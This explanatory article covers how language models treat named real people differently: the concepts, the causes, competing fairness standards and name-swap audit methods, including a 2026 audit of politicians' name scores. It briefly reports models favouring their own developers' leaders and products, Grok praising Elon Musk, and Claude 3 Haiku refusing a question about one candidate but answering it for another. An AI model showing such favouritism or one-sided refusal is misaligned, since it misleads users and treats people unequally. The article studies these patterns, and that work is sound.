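# How language models treat named real people differently: measuring it, tracing it and reducing it

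## What it means for a language model to favour a named person

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not treat all real people alike. Differential regard is a systematic difference in how a model describes, judges or chooses between named real people. As an illustration, take an imaginary country with two well-known politicians, Ingrid Halloway and Tobias Renn, and a model whose job is to label news sentences as positive, neutral or negative towards the person in them:

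> Ingrid Halloway has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict.
>
> Tobias Renn has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict.

The model labels the first sentence positive and the second neutral. Only the name differs, so the name must account for the change. The sentence comes from *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), which put the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 such sentences. It tested seven models in six languages, and in every combination of model and language some labels changed with the name. A follow-up, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), adds a caution that applies to all such tests: the scores describe the models, not the merits of the people.

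The word "systematic" matters in the definition because chatbots usually answer with some randomness, so the same question can get two different replies. One changed label may be an accident, but a name that lowers labels across hundreds of sentences is much harder to explain by chance.

### Associations, evaluations and choices

To say that a model "favours" someone can mean at least three things, and discussions of bias often run them together.

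An association is a link between a name and other words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured associations by giving a model a shuffled list of words, half from one category (such as pleasant words) and half from its opposite, and asking it to write one of two names or group labels next to each word. If all the pleasant words go to one name and all the unpleasant words to the other, the score is 1 or −1, depending on the direction. An even split gives 0. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used a similar task with the heads of three AI companies, in which a model with no preference would favour each person in near 50% of its pairings. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, about 80% of its pairings favoured Sam Altman of OpenAI over Dario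 Amodei of Anthropic, but only 38% favoured Altman over Sundar Pichai of Google.

An evaluation is a judgement that the model expresses in writing, such as a grade, a label like the one in the opening example, or the tone of a biography. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers had 19 models write about 3,991 political figures and then rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably each text portrayed its subject.

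A model can favour a person in a choice by picking them over someone else for an interview, a recommendation or a benefit. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a stable disposition to choose. They had 20 models rank tasks and also carry out the ones they picked. The definition also applies to choices between people, so a pick that reverses when the two names swap places in the question is not a preference for either person.

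The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) divides its field in nearly the same way, into word association, generated text and decision-making. The division is useful because a model can show bias in one of these without the others. Bai and colleagues first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed. When a question gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. It then assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Its decisions were biased in the same direction, but across the eight models in the study, bias was weaker in decisions than in associations. Larger models tended to show stronger bias in associations but not in decisions. Lehr and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs yet does not systematically favour men when it selects candidates for them.

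Part of the explanation is probably that developers train their models hardest on what users can see and object to. An openly hostile biography would draw complaints, and a lopsided list of word pairs would not. The conditions of the test matter too. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing task with reasoning switched on, so that the model worked through intermediate steps before it answered. The average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly moved, from 0.52 to 0.49, and neither did Llama 3.3. (OpenAI's figures also fell sharply, but there the comparison was between two different models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.)

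A model's choices also depend on the form of the question. Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their behaviour reveals, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, which may endorse one principle in general and follow another in a concrete case. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models consistently answer "depends" or "equal preference" in concrete scenarios when the format allows it. A forced choice rules out those answers, so it can bring out a ranking of two people that the model would not otherwise give. The same model may still write even-handed biographies of both.

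Most of this evidence concerns social groups and abstract values. It is a fairly safe inference that the same gaps exist for named individuals, so a model that shows no favouritism in one kind of regard may still show it in another.

### Why none of this shows that a model has feelings

A steady preference for one person does not necessarily mean that a language model likes that person. The closest evidence for such a link comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The company's researchers found patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. When they strengthened a pattern for a pleasant emotion while the model read an option, the model became more likely to choose that option. The options were activities, such as helping with a fraud or being trusted with something important, and not people. Anthropic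 says the findings do not show whether language models feel anything.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even the company's phrase "functional emotions" goes too far. They see narrower attention and faster decisions as part of what fear is, but a language model runs the same fixed computation at every step, whatever the text is about. Goldenberg and Gross take a stable internal pattern for "afraid" as a sign that the model has learned the concept, much as it has learned others.

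It is also unclear whether a preference would belong to the model or to the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, first as its usual helpful assistant and then under instructions to play an evil character. From each set of choices they fitted utilities, numbers that are higher for the tasks a model picks more often. The two sets of utilities were slightly opposed (a correlation of −0.15), although the model was the same. If a short instruction can change the choices this much, they are weak evidence that the model has a lasting attachment to anything.

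None of this proves that models have no experiences, but an auditor does not have to settle that question, because a candidate whom a screening tool marks down is worse off either way. "Favour" is shorthand for a pattern in a model's output.

### How a model comes to know a person

The first source is pretraining. The developer trains the model to predict each next word in trillions of words of text, largely from the public internet. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model keeps these numbers but no copies of the text. The company filters out sites that compile personal data, but acknowledges that its models may learn to recognise public figures.

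When a name appears, a language model becomes more likely to produce words that often stood near that name in the training text. Ordinary words work the same way. Apsel and Jones give the example of "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to occur near words like "damage" and "illness" and takes on some of their tone. A politician's name can presumably pick up the tone of press coverage in the same way. If almost nothing has been written about a person, the model has only what the name itself suggests, such as a gender or a country.

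Pretraining alone produces a base model, which does little but continue text. OpenAI (2023) notes that the GPT-4 base model, when asked to write a story about a princess, would usually extend the request with something like "who loves horses". To turn the base model into an assistant, people write sample answers and rate the answers the model gives. A reward model trained on those ratings then scores far more answers than people could read, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model. The raters' opinions of public figures can influence the model at this stage, as can the developer's guidelines on how to write about them. Guidelines cannot cover every situation, and Anthropic suggests that the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human behaviour from pretraining.

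Users interact with a product built around that model, and the product adds its own influences. One that can have a large effect is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the model reads before the user's message. On ChatGPT's public website, Lehr and colleagues found that 98% of GPT-4o's word pairings favoured GPT over its rival Gemini. Through the programming interface, without the website's instructions, the figure was 53%, no different from chance. Adding one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. These were product names, but the same influence can affect how a model treats people's names. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has drawn attention for its lavish praise of Musk.

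Web search adds text that the model never saw in training. The product fetches pages and gives them to the model with the question, so an article published this morning can change the answer, and a difference in how the model treats two people may come from which pages the search returned. A product with memory also stores details from a user's earlier conversations, so two users may get different accounts of the same politician. An auditor therefore starts a new session for each question and records the date and whether search and memory were on.

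### Bias about a person, a group or an issue

Group bias is for or against a category of people, such as women or people from a certain country, and affects individuals only as members of that category. Issue bias is for or against a policy, as when a model supports a higher carbon tax no matter who proposes it. Differential regard is for or against a particular person, and separating it from the other two takes some care.

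Elbouanani and colleagues used invented names to separate bias towards a named person from group bias. For each politician, they had GPT-4 make up a person of the same gender, birth year and country, then ran the sentences again with the invented names. Most of the difference disappeared, so most of the effect depended on the models knowing who the politician was. The remaining differences were small. The models rated female names slightly more positively than male ones (+0.03 against −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names somewhat lower. The control doesn't show which part of the models' knowledge mattered, because an invented name removes party, office, record and fame all at once. Party is a likely candidate, since the models gave very similar labels to Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, socialist leaders in two countries (0.92 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern), and to Joe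 Biden and Kamala Harris (0.90).

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, pulled party and issue apart. They asked models to vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, first with no party named. Then they put the same motions to the models again, crediting each one to every party in turn. With R as 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against, the effect of naming party x over n motions is

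EBI(x) = (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(no party, i)] × 100%

where EBI stands for Entity Bias Index and i runs over the motions. If a model backs 60 of 100 motions when they are anonymous and 52 when they carry a party's name, that party's index is −8%. The index is a net figure, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and a party can score zero even though its name changed many votes.

The models showed both kinds of bias. On anonymous motions, their votes agreed most with left-wing and centre-left parties in all three countries, which is issue bias. Naming a party without changing the motion's wording lowered support most consistently when the party was right-conservative or far-right. Increases in support were smaller and followed no clear political pattern. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but the design would work on any model.

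A model may treat a politician who represents a party differently for several reasons at once. Suppose it summarises two candidates' speeches and one summary comes out colder. The model may have reacted to the proposals, the party or the speaker. Giving both candidates the same speech removes the effect of the proposals. Comparing each candidate with colleagues from the same party shows roughly how much of the difference is due to the party, and using invented names shows how much is due to gender or nationality. These comparisons never separate the causes perfectly, because party colleagues differ in fame and a well-known politician's name signals the party even when the text does not mention it.

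### Who is affected, and the order of an audit

The person described has the most direct interest in how a model treats them, but often the least chance of finding out. OpenAI lets people in certain jurisdictions object to its models' processing of their personal information, and it may weigh these requests against freedom of expression and the public interest. It could easily decide against removing a politician's information. Removal is also poorly suited to correcting a grade that is half a point too low.

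Chen and colleagues point out that voters are affected because a chatbot usually gives one composed answer, whereas a search engine gives a list of sources. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study of 3,991 figures, told Dolan that the effects may be small in isolation but could become substantial given how widely people will use these models.

Favouritism also affects organisations that use a model in an automated process. If an analyst uses one to measure how newspapers cover two candidates, the resulting score will combine the papers' slant with the model's. A moderation system may remove a comment about one politician and leave up the same words about another. In recruitment, a small difference in score can decide who makes a shortlist, and the employer may not know that the name affected the score.

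An audit starts by setting a standard for which differences in treatment are acceptable, because two politicians with different records should not get identical biographies. The auditor then measures the associations, evaluations or choices that matter in the product. If a difference persists when the measurements are repeated, the auditor looks for its cause, since a fault in the system prompt needs a different repair from a fault in the training text. The next step is to assess who is harmed and how badly. The last is to correct the problem and repeat the original measurements, because a change that evens out a model's written judgements may leave its choices unchanged.

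## Deciding what fair treatment of individuals would be

When a model treats two people differently, the auditor still has to decide whether the difference is unfair. At least five standards can be used to decide this, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same answer. An auditor who chooses a standard after seeing the results can make almost any model pass or fail.

Suppose that Ingrid Halloway and Tobias Renn, the imaginary politicians from the opening example, are both senators in their second term. Three years ago a court convicted Renn of taking a bribe from a harbour contractor. Halloway has no convictions. Renn is still the more popular of the two, with 54% of voters viewing him favourably against 41% for her. Users ask a model three questions:

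1. Is the sentence "Senator ___ got the harbour reopened two months early" positive, neutral or negative towards the senator?
2. Who is Senator ___? (The model answers with a short biography.)
3. Which of the two should I vote for?

### Five standards

Invariance means that changing the name in a text does not change the model's answer when the rest of the text settles it. If M(t, a) is the model's answer to text t with person a's name in it, then M(t, a) = M(t, b) for any two people a and b, provided that t settles the answer. Elbouanani and colleagues audit models against this standard, which also works for countries and companies. One of their test sentences describes a policy roadmap whose funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether the sentence is about Sweden or Algeria, so a model that labels the two differently has relied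 on the name instead of the evidence.

Invariance to names is the wrong standard when the name is part of the evidence. "Senator ___ has no criminal convictions" is true of Halloway and false of Renn, so a fact-checking model's answer should depend on the name. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences they measure may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. A model can also achieve invariance by performing badly, for example by labeling every sentence neutral.

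Parity means that comparable people get comparable treatment. It is useful for open questions, where no text settles the answer, and it can expose favouritism that nobody would notice in one answer alone, as when a model lists one new senator's bills and another's blunders. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of it "uniform neutrality" and gives the example that a model asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Barack Obama. Parity fails for Halloway and Renn, who hold the same office and have served equally long. On those grounds their biographies should be equally warm, but the model could manage that only by playing down Renn's conviction or finding something bad to write about Halloway.

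An accurate model treats people more or less favorably according to their records. Renn's conviction is a matter of fact, and no reasonable idea of fairness requires a model to disregard it. But the record does not determine how much the conviction should count, such as how many points a bribe should take off a rating on a five-point scale, or whether a biography should mention the bribe in its first sentence or its last. Two biographies can contain only true statements and still leave opposite impressions. Records are also uneven, because a senator whom journalists have investigated for years will have more known faults than one they have ignored.

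Agreement with public opinion means that the model views people the way the public does. This is the right standard when the question is about the public, such as when a campaign wants to estimate a poll. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) found, though, that models overestimated Kamala Harris's ratings. For other questions, the standard makes the model repeat the public's mistakes. If most voters believed a false rumour about Halloway, a model that met this standard would be cold towards her too. It is also unclear which public should count, since Renn may be loved in his home region and disliked elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues describe an extreme version, "reflective neutrality", in which the model mirrors each user's bias. Users may like the result, but it can reinforce what they already believe.

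Abstention means that the model evaluates nobody. It is easiest to justify for questions about voting, because a widely used chatbot could influence many people at once. Fisher and colleagues credit refusal with safety, clarity and fairness, but not with being useful or leaving users in control. Abstention stops being fair when the model refuses for only one person. In the data that Parikh and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's ratings but did predict Trump's. A factual answer can also imply a judgement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies with the current share, it hasn't answered the question, but the user may take the figure as an endorsement.

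Applied to the two senators, the standards lead to these answers:

| Standard | Label for the harbour sentence | Biographies | Whom to vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Positive for both | Does not apply, as no text settles the answer | Does not apply |
| Parity | The same label for both | Equal length and warmth, if office and seniority are what make them comparable | No preference, on the same condition |
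| Accuracy | Positive for both | The conviction appears in Renn's; Halloway's has no equivalent | The two records, but no winner until the voter says what matters |
| Public opinion | More favourable for Renn, if it applies at all | Warmer for Renn | Renn |
| Abstention | No label | Bare facts, including the conviction | No recommendation |

There is little disagreement over the harbour sentence, which is probably why audits of sentence labels are easier to defend than audits of biographies. In the biographies, accuracy and parity conflict. Including the conviction makes Renn's biography less favourable than Halloway's, but omitting it leaves out something readers need to know. On the vote, following public opinion means recommending the senator who took a bribe. Following the record does not necessarily mean recommending Halloway, because a voter who cares mainly about harbours could reasonably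 choose Renn. Averaging the five standards would not help, because a partial mention of the conviction would satisfy none of them.

### The choice of a counterpart

Testing for parity requires a matched pair, two people alike in every respect the auditor wants to hold constant. Such pairs are especially hard to find among heads of government. In a hypothetical example, Marta Ilves governed her country for eleven years, halved unemployment and jailed two newspaper editors. Owen Calder, who led the country next door, resigned after eight months, having passed one budget and lost a vote of confidence. A model writes a long, mixed assessment of Ilves and a short, cold one of Calder.

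If holding the same office makes Calder and Ilves comparable, the model has been unfair to Calder. If length of service matters too, the auditor should compare Calder with another prime minister who lasted less than a year, and the comparison with Ilves shows nothing. The auditor could also match on press freedom and compare Ilves with another leader who jailed journalists. That test might show whether the model favours one of the two, but not whether it is too lenient towards leaders who jail journalists, because both of them did.

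Let r(a) be the list of facts about person a on which the auditor matches. For a question q, parity then requires

M(q, a) ≈ M(q, b) whenever r(a) = r(b)

Only facts on the list may justify different treatment, so leaving out press freedom implies that jailing editors should make no difference to how a model describes a leader. Including it implies that jailing editors may make a difference. Both are political views, and the auditor has adopted one of them before testing the model. Neither an empty list nor a complete one is useful. An empty list would require a model to treat everyone in the world alike. If the list included every fact, nobody would have a counterpart, so no model could ever fail.

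Comparing Trump and Obama raises the same difficulty. Both were elected president twice, but they differ in party, in the laws they signed and in their dealings with the courts. Supporters and critics of either man could name a difference that they think makes the two a poor match.

An auditor has to choose whom to compare a person with, but can make the choice less arbitrary by publishing the list, with reasons, before running the test. Repeating the test with several lists also helps. If a model is colder to Calder than to other short-lived prime ministers, to others in his party and to others who lost a vote of confidence, an objection to any one of those comparisons matters much less. If the result holds for only one list, the auditor should say that it depends on that list.

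### Whether neutrality is possible

The trouble with counterparts is part of an older dispute in political philosophy over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, retells an example by the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father to step in. The older, stronger child will win whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. He is neutral in one sense, but the younger child may find it a very odd form of neutrality. A chatbot that declines to discuss either of two candidates is in a similar position, because the better-known candidate needs its help less.

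In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz defined neutrality strictly. To be neutral between two parties, a person must help or hinder them equally, and must do so because it is equal. Raz argued that this depends on a baseline, the situation against which we measure help and hindrance. His example was Uruguay, which had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when they went to war. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries something that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as a hindrance, Uruguay was not neutral when it stayed out. Yet most people would say that Uruguay would give up its neutrality if it began supplying one side during the war. Raz thought that there are always several such baselines, and no rational grounds for preferring one.

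Wojciech Sadurski, another philosopher, replied that the parties' reasonable expectations decide the question. In his view, neither country had counted on Uruguay, so Uruguay hindered nobody. Iwasa answers that expectations vary with what people assume, even in the same circumstances. Expectations are an especially weak guide for chatbots, because people have had only a few years to form any.

Iwasa adds an arithmetic argument. If two citizens want some good in the amounts −4 and 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 away from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion (1,004, 994 and 999), but nobody wants 1,000. A chatbot that refuses every question about every politician is neutral in a similar way.

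Fisher and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They point out that the political centre is itself a position, and that a commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance. Nobody can fully know the intentions behind an answer or predict its effects. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with their own views produce the training data, and a model that is neutral on average may still give biased individual answers.

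These arguments are convincing against perfect neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting every reasonable view or labelling the answer as slanted. Others apply to a whole system, and one relies on users being able to choose between models with different biases. Fisher and colleagues support approximation by quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality.

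The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Once an auditor has chosen a baseline, such as parity between senators of equal seniority, one model can be closer to it than another. Raz's objection applies to the choice of baseline, and no measurement can show that matching on seniority was neutral. How close a real model can get to the baseline is a separate, practical question.

One treatment of two people can be fairer than another even if no neutral standpoint exists, though some people conclude otherwise. Raz used Montefiore's example of a father and his two children to show that neutrality and fairness are different things. If they are, proving that neutrality is impossible does not prove that fairness is. The father may have no neutral option, but hearing both children out is still fairer than letting the stronger one win.

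Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, gives a second reason, which is that neutral conduct does not need a neutral justification. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to protect its friendship with Sweden. It would still be neutral in the quarrel, even though its motive is not impartial. Patten bases the state's duty of neutrality on a value he openly calls liberal, a fair opportunity for people to live by their own ideas of the good. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* likewise suggests that deeper values must decide which kind of neutrality to aim for. An auditor can therefore start from a value such as "a model should not harm people's reputations without evidence" without claiming that the value is neutral. Someone who rejects that value will not be persuaded, but very few people would reject it if their own reputation were at risk.

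In other cases, all the plausible baselines agree. If one model reports Renn's bribery conviction and another adds a fraud conviction that never happened, the second has treated him worse.

Patten's account also helps to settle what an audit should measure. He separates neutral intentions, neutral effects and neutral treatment. In one example, a town opens a field to any team sport. Softball players benefit a great deal, but the town's few cricketers still cannot find enough people for a game, so the effects are unequal even though the town treated both groups alike. For language models, treatment is the most practical of the three to audit. A developer's intentions are hard to establish, and a developer with good intentions can still produce a biased model. The effects on a politician's career have too many other causes. Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason, but one that other considerations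 can sometimes outweigh, and in a biography the truth about a conviction is surely one of them.

### Wikipedia's rules as a working example

Wikipedia's volunteers have been writing about living people, including politicians of every kind, for more than two decades. They rely mainly on accuracy. For what accuracy leaves open, they use a rule called due weight, which gives each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) stress that the aim of a neutral point of view (NPOV) is an impartial summary, not impartial content. If the reliable sources on a person are mostly critical, the article will be too, and editors do not look for praise to even it out.

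Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, as it stood in May 2024, adds stricter rules. Editors must immediately remove any contentious claim that lacks a good source, whether flattering or damaging, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to include it. They avoid contentious labels unless reliable sources commonly use them for that person. Wikipedia generally tolerates temporarily unbalanced articles on the theory that somebody will improve them, but the policy does not allow this for biographies because unbalanced ones can do harm in the meantime.

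When several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair and the politician denies it, the article should cite the newspapers, include the denial and describe the affair as alleged rather than as fact. Editors presume that anyone accused of a crime is innocent until a court convicts them. If the accused is not a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out.

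Under this policy, a biography of Renn written before the trial would have covered the accusation and any denial, as long as several reliable sources had reported the accusation. A biography written today includes the conviction but does not call him "corrupt" in the encyclopedia's own voice unless reliable sources commonly do. Having worked with Renn is not enough reason to mention bribery in Halloway's article, since the policy warns against guilt by association. Most of these rules would work for a chatbot, and an auditor can turn them into a checklist.

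The approach's most serious known weakness is its dependence on sources. If the press in Halloway and Renn's country is slanted, a faithful summary will be slanted in the same way. The policy also warns of circular reporting, in which a newspaper copies a claim from Wikipedia and a Wikipedia editor later cites the newspaper as proof. Language models could easily make this worse because they learn from both Wikipedia and newspapers.

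Due weight is harder to check than tone. Johnson and colleagues note that nobody can judge an article's neutrality without comparing it to another account of the subject, which brings back the problem of choosing a comparison. Live controversies are especially difficult because the sources have not yet settled. Pleasant wording can hide the problem, since a paragraph with an even tone may still leave out the main criticism. Bayer and Bri (2026), in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, cover a study in which participants judged AI edits to be more neutral and more fluent than human ones. According to the study's title, models also misapply the neutrality rules.

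The rules also vary between languages. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 language editions with a formal neutrality policy, out of more than 300, and some of those communities have few news sources in their own language. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise the policies, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025). The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in June 2026 that editors were commenting on a proposed global standard.

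Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, objects to the principle. Under the neutrality policy, editors should avoid "false balance", which means treating views equally when reliable sources support them unequally. Sanger argues that this favours some views without regard to how common they are in the general population, and calls it the reverse of neutral. He is right that somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and that those decisions are open to dispute. But weighting views by their popularity would bring in the faults of the public-opinion standard, which can be severe for a living person, since a false rumour may have more believers than the correction.

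Language models can also create false balance. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought these questions called for a direct answer, but the model presented several sides 68.8% of the time. A model that did the same in a biography would present a court's verdict as one opinion among several.

### Which standard suits which use

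Invariance is the natural choice for classification, because the task is to judge a text and the text usually contains what the model needs. The auditor should first remove any sentence whose correct label depends on who the person is. Fact-checking is an exception, where accuracy should come first.

For biographies, accuracy should decide which facts are included, and due weight should decide how much space each one gets. Parity works better as a check across many people than as a rule for any one pair. For example, an auditor can collect biographies of senators with similarly serious convictions and see whether the conviction appears earlier for one party's senators than for the other's. Because every senator in the comparison has a conviction, the check creates no pressure to leave it out.

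The right standard for a ranking depends on what the user wants ranked. If an employer ranks applicants by their CVs, changing the names should not change the order, so invariance applies. A list of the senators who passed the most bills should be judged by its accuracy, and a list of the most admired senators by how well it reflects public opinion. If a user asks who is the better person without giving a criterion, the model can ask for one or abstain. Picking someone anyway would mean using a criterion that the user cannot see.

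When asked for voting advice, the model should provide facts without recommending a candidate. It can set out both senators' records, including Renn's conviction, in comparable detail and explain how each record bears on the voter's priorities. Fisher and colleagues note that identical answers for everyone work poorly when a user wants a candidate recommended, and letting voters state their own priorities partly solves this. The refusal has to cover every candidate, because a model that declines to judge Halloway but praises Renn is in effect recommending Renn.

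## Swapping names in otherwise identical text

A name swap tests whether a model meets the invariance standard. The auditor writes a sentence with a gap, fills it with one name after another and records the model's answer each time. The method is older than today's chatbots. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) found that one toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

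Elbouanani and colleagues ran two large tests that swapped politicians' names, one in 2025 and one in 2026. The 2026 test has a more developed method, so it better shows how name swapping works.

### From a list of people to a name score

Elbouanani and colleagues first identified the politicians mentioned most often in a large archive of news articles. They looked up each politician's party in public databases and placed the parties on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. To avoid over-representing some countries and the political mainstream, they limited the number of politicians from each country and took extra ones from parts of the scale that had few. They could not balance gender as well, and about 80% of the 984 politicians they selected are men.

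Next come the sentences, each of which should settle the right answer without the name. The researchers picked four tasks that a political analyst might give a model:

- the sentiment a sentence expresses towards a politician (positive, neutral or negative)
- the quality of the leadership it describes (excellent, good, bad or catastrophic)
- the intent behind a policy (public good, populism or lobbying)
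- the severity of an ethical concern (a minor lapse, a conflict of interest or something that requires investigation)

For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with an X in place of the name. Each request gave the label the sentence should imply and five random keywords to include, which kept the sentences from sounding alike. The requests also ruled out real places and events. In one sentence, financial disclosures reveal that X had undisclosed business ties with firms affected by a policy, which is a conflict of interest whoever X is.

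The researchers then put every name into every sentence and asked each model for a label. They recorded more than the label itself. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every word it could produce, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can read those probabilities. Each label also has a weight, such as 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. The raw score of name e in sentence s is the expected weight:

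score(e, s) = Σ w(l) × P(l | s, e)

Here l runs over the labels, w(l) is a label's weight and P(l | s, e) is the probability that the model gives it.

A scathing sentence gets a low raw score with any name in it. To remove the effect of the sentence, the researchers took the mean μ(s) and the standard deviation σ(s) of its scores over all 984 names, and calculated

δ(e, s) = [score(e, s) − μ(s)] / σ(s)

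The result is the name's distance from the average name, in standard deviations. Averaging it over the n sentences of a task gives the name score for that task:

Δ(e) = (1/n) × Σ δ(e, s)

The mean of the four task scores is the politician's overall name score.

### Reading a name score

Suppose the sentence is "Reporters gave Senator ___'s speech a mixed reception". To keep the numbers simple, let the weights be 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. (Subtracting 2 from every weight changes the raw scores but not δ, because the mean moves by the same amount.) Averaged over all the names, a model gives "positive" a probability of 30%, "neutral" 50% and "negative" 20%, so the sentence's mean is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The standard deviation is 0.20. With Tobias Renn's name in the gap, the probabilities are 22%, 49% and 29%, and his raw score is −0.07. Then

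δ = (−0.07 − 0.10) / 0.20 = −0.85

That is a large negative score, but "neutral" is still the most probable label, so someone who saw only the labels would find no difference between Renn and the average politician.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose another sentence is so clear that nearly every name scores close to 0.900, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If Renn scores 0.8983, his δ is again −0.85, although the shift in expected weight is a hundredth as large. But when two labels are almost tied, a shift of one percentage point may be enough to change the answer. An auditor who cares about practical effects should therefore report the raw shift and the share of labels that change alongside the name score.

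In the 2026 audit, Alexei Navalny had one of the highest name scores, +0.50, but the models' accuracy on sentences with his name was only 0.03 below average on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1. No politician's name improved accuracy by more than 0.007. Accuracy doesn't fully capture changed labels, because it stays the same when a name corrects some answers and spoils as many others. In another test, Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns in online comments with famous names, and estimated that roughly 10 to 40% of the comments a classifier had labelled toxic could change label, depending on its threshold for toxicity.

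A name score is also relative to the other names in the test. If an auditor added fifty dictators to the list, everyone else's score would probably rise. The alternative is to compare each name with no name at all. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, before Spain's general election of November 2026. They took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties and removed the names of the leaders and their parties. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, playing a range of invented people with different values, then judged each post four times, once with no author and once as the work of each leader. On a scale from −1 to 1, naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered support by 0.10 on average, and naming Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. About a third of the individual answers changed.

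If the three names were measured against their own average, Sánchez and Feijóo would each appear to gain 0.03 and Abascal to lose 0.06, and the penalty that all three share would no longer be visible. This hardly matters for differential regard, which is about how the names compare with each other, but it matters to someone deciding whether to show a model the author's name at all.

### What the 2026 audit found

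The audit covered 16 open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. It used English, Russian and Chinese, and four versions of the prompt, with or without worked examples and with labels as words or as numbers. The researchers ran the same kind of test on countries and companies, for a total of 1.9 billion data points, about 784 million of them for politicians. These politicians had the most extreme overall scores:

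| Highest name scores | | Lowest name scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.55 | Donald Trump | −0.87 |
| Alexei Navalny | +0.50 | Silvio Berlusconi | −0.63 |
| Joe Biden | +0.37 | Marine Le Pen | −0.52 |
| Caroline Lucas | +0.32 | Vladimir Zhirinovsky | −0.45 |
| Jeremy Corbyn | +0.31 | Viktor Yanukovych | −0.45 |

Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre averaged +0.040, and those of the right and far right averaged −0.052. The gap of 0.092 is small beside the scores in the table, but the audit reports it as a large effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.96. Cohen's d is the gap divided by the spread of the politicians' scores, so that spread must be only about 0.1. The normalisation sets the spread within any one sentence to 1. Most names must therefore raise the answer in some sentences or models and lower it in others, so that the effects nearly cancel. A name like Trump's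 or Ardern's is unusual because it consistently moves the answers in one direction.

The gap between women (+0.075) and men (−0.019) was about as wide. The two gaps overlap, since women make up 23% of the left-to-centre group but only 13% of the right and far-right group. However, this overlap accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.092 political gap (a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share of women, multiplied by the gender gap of 0.094).

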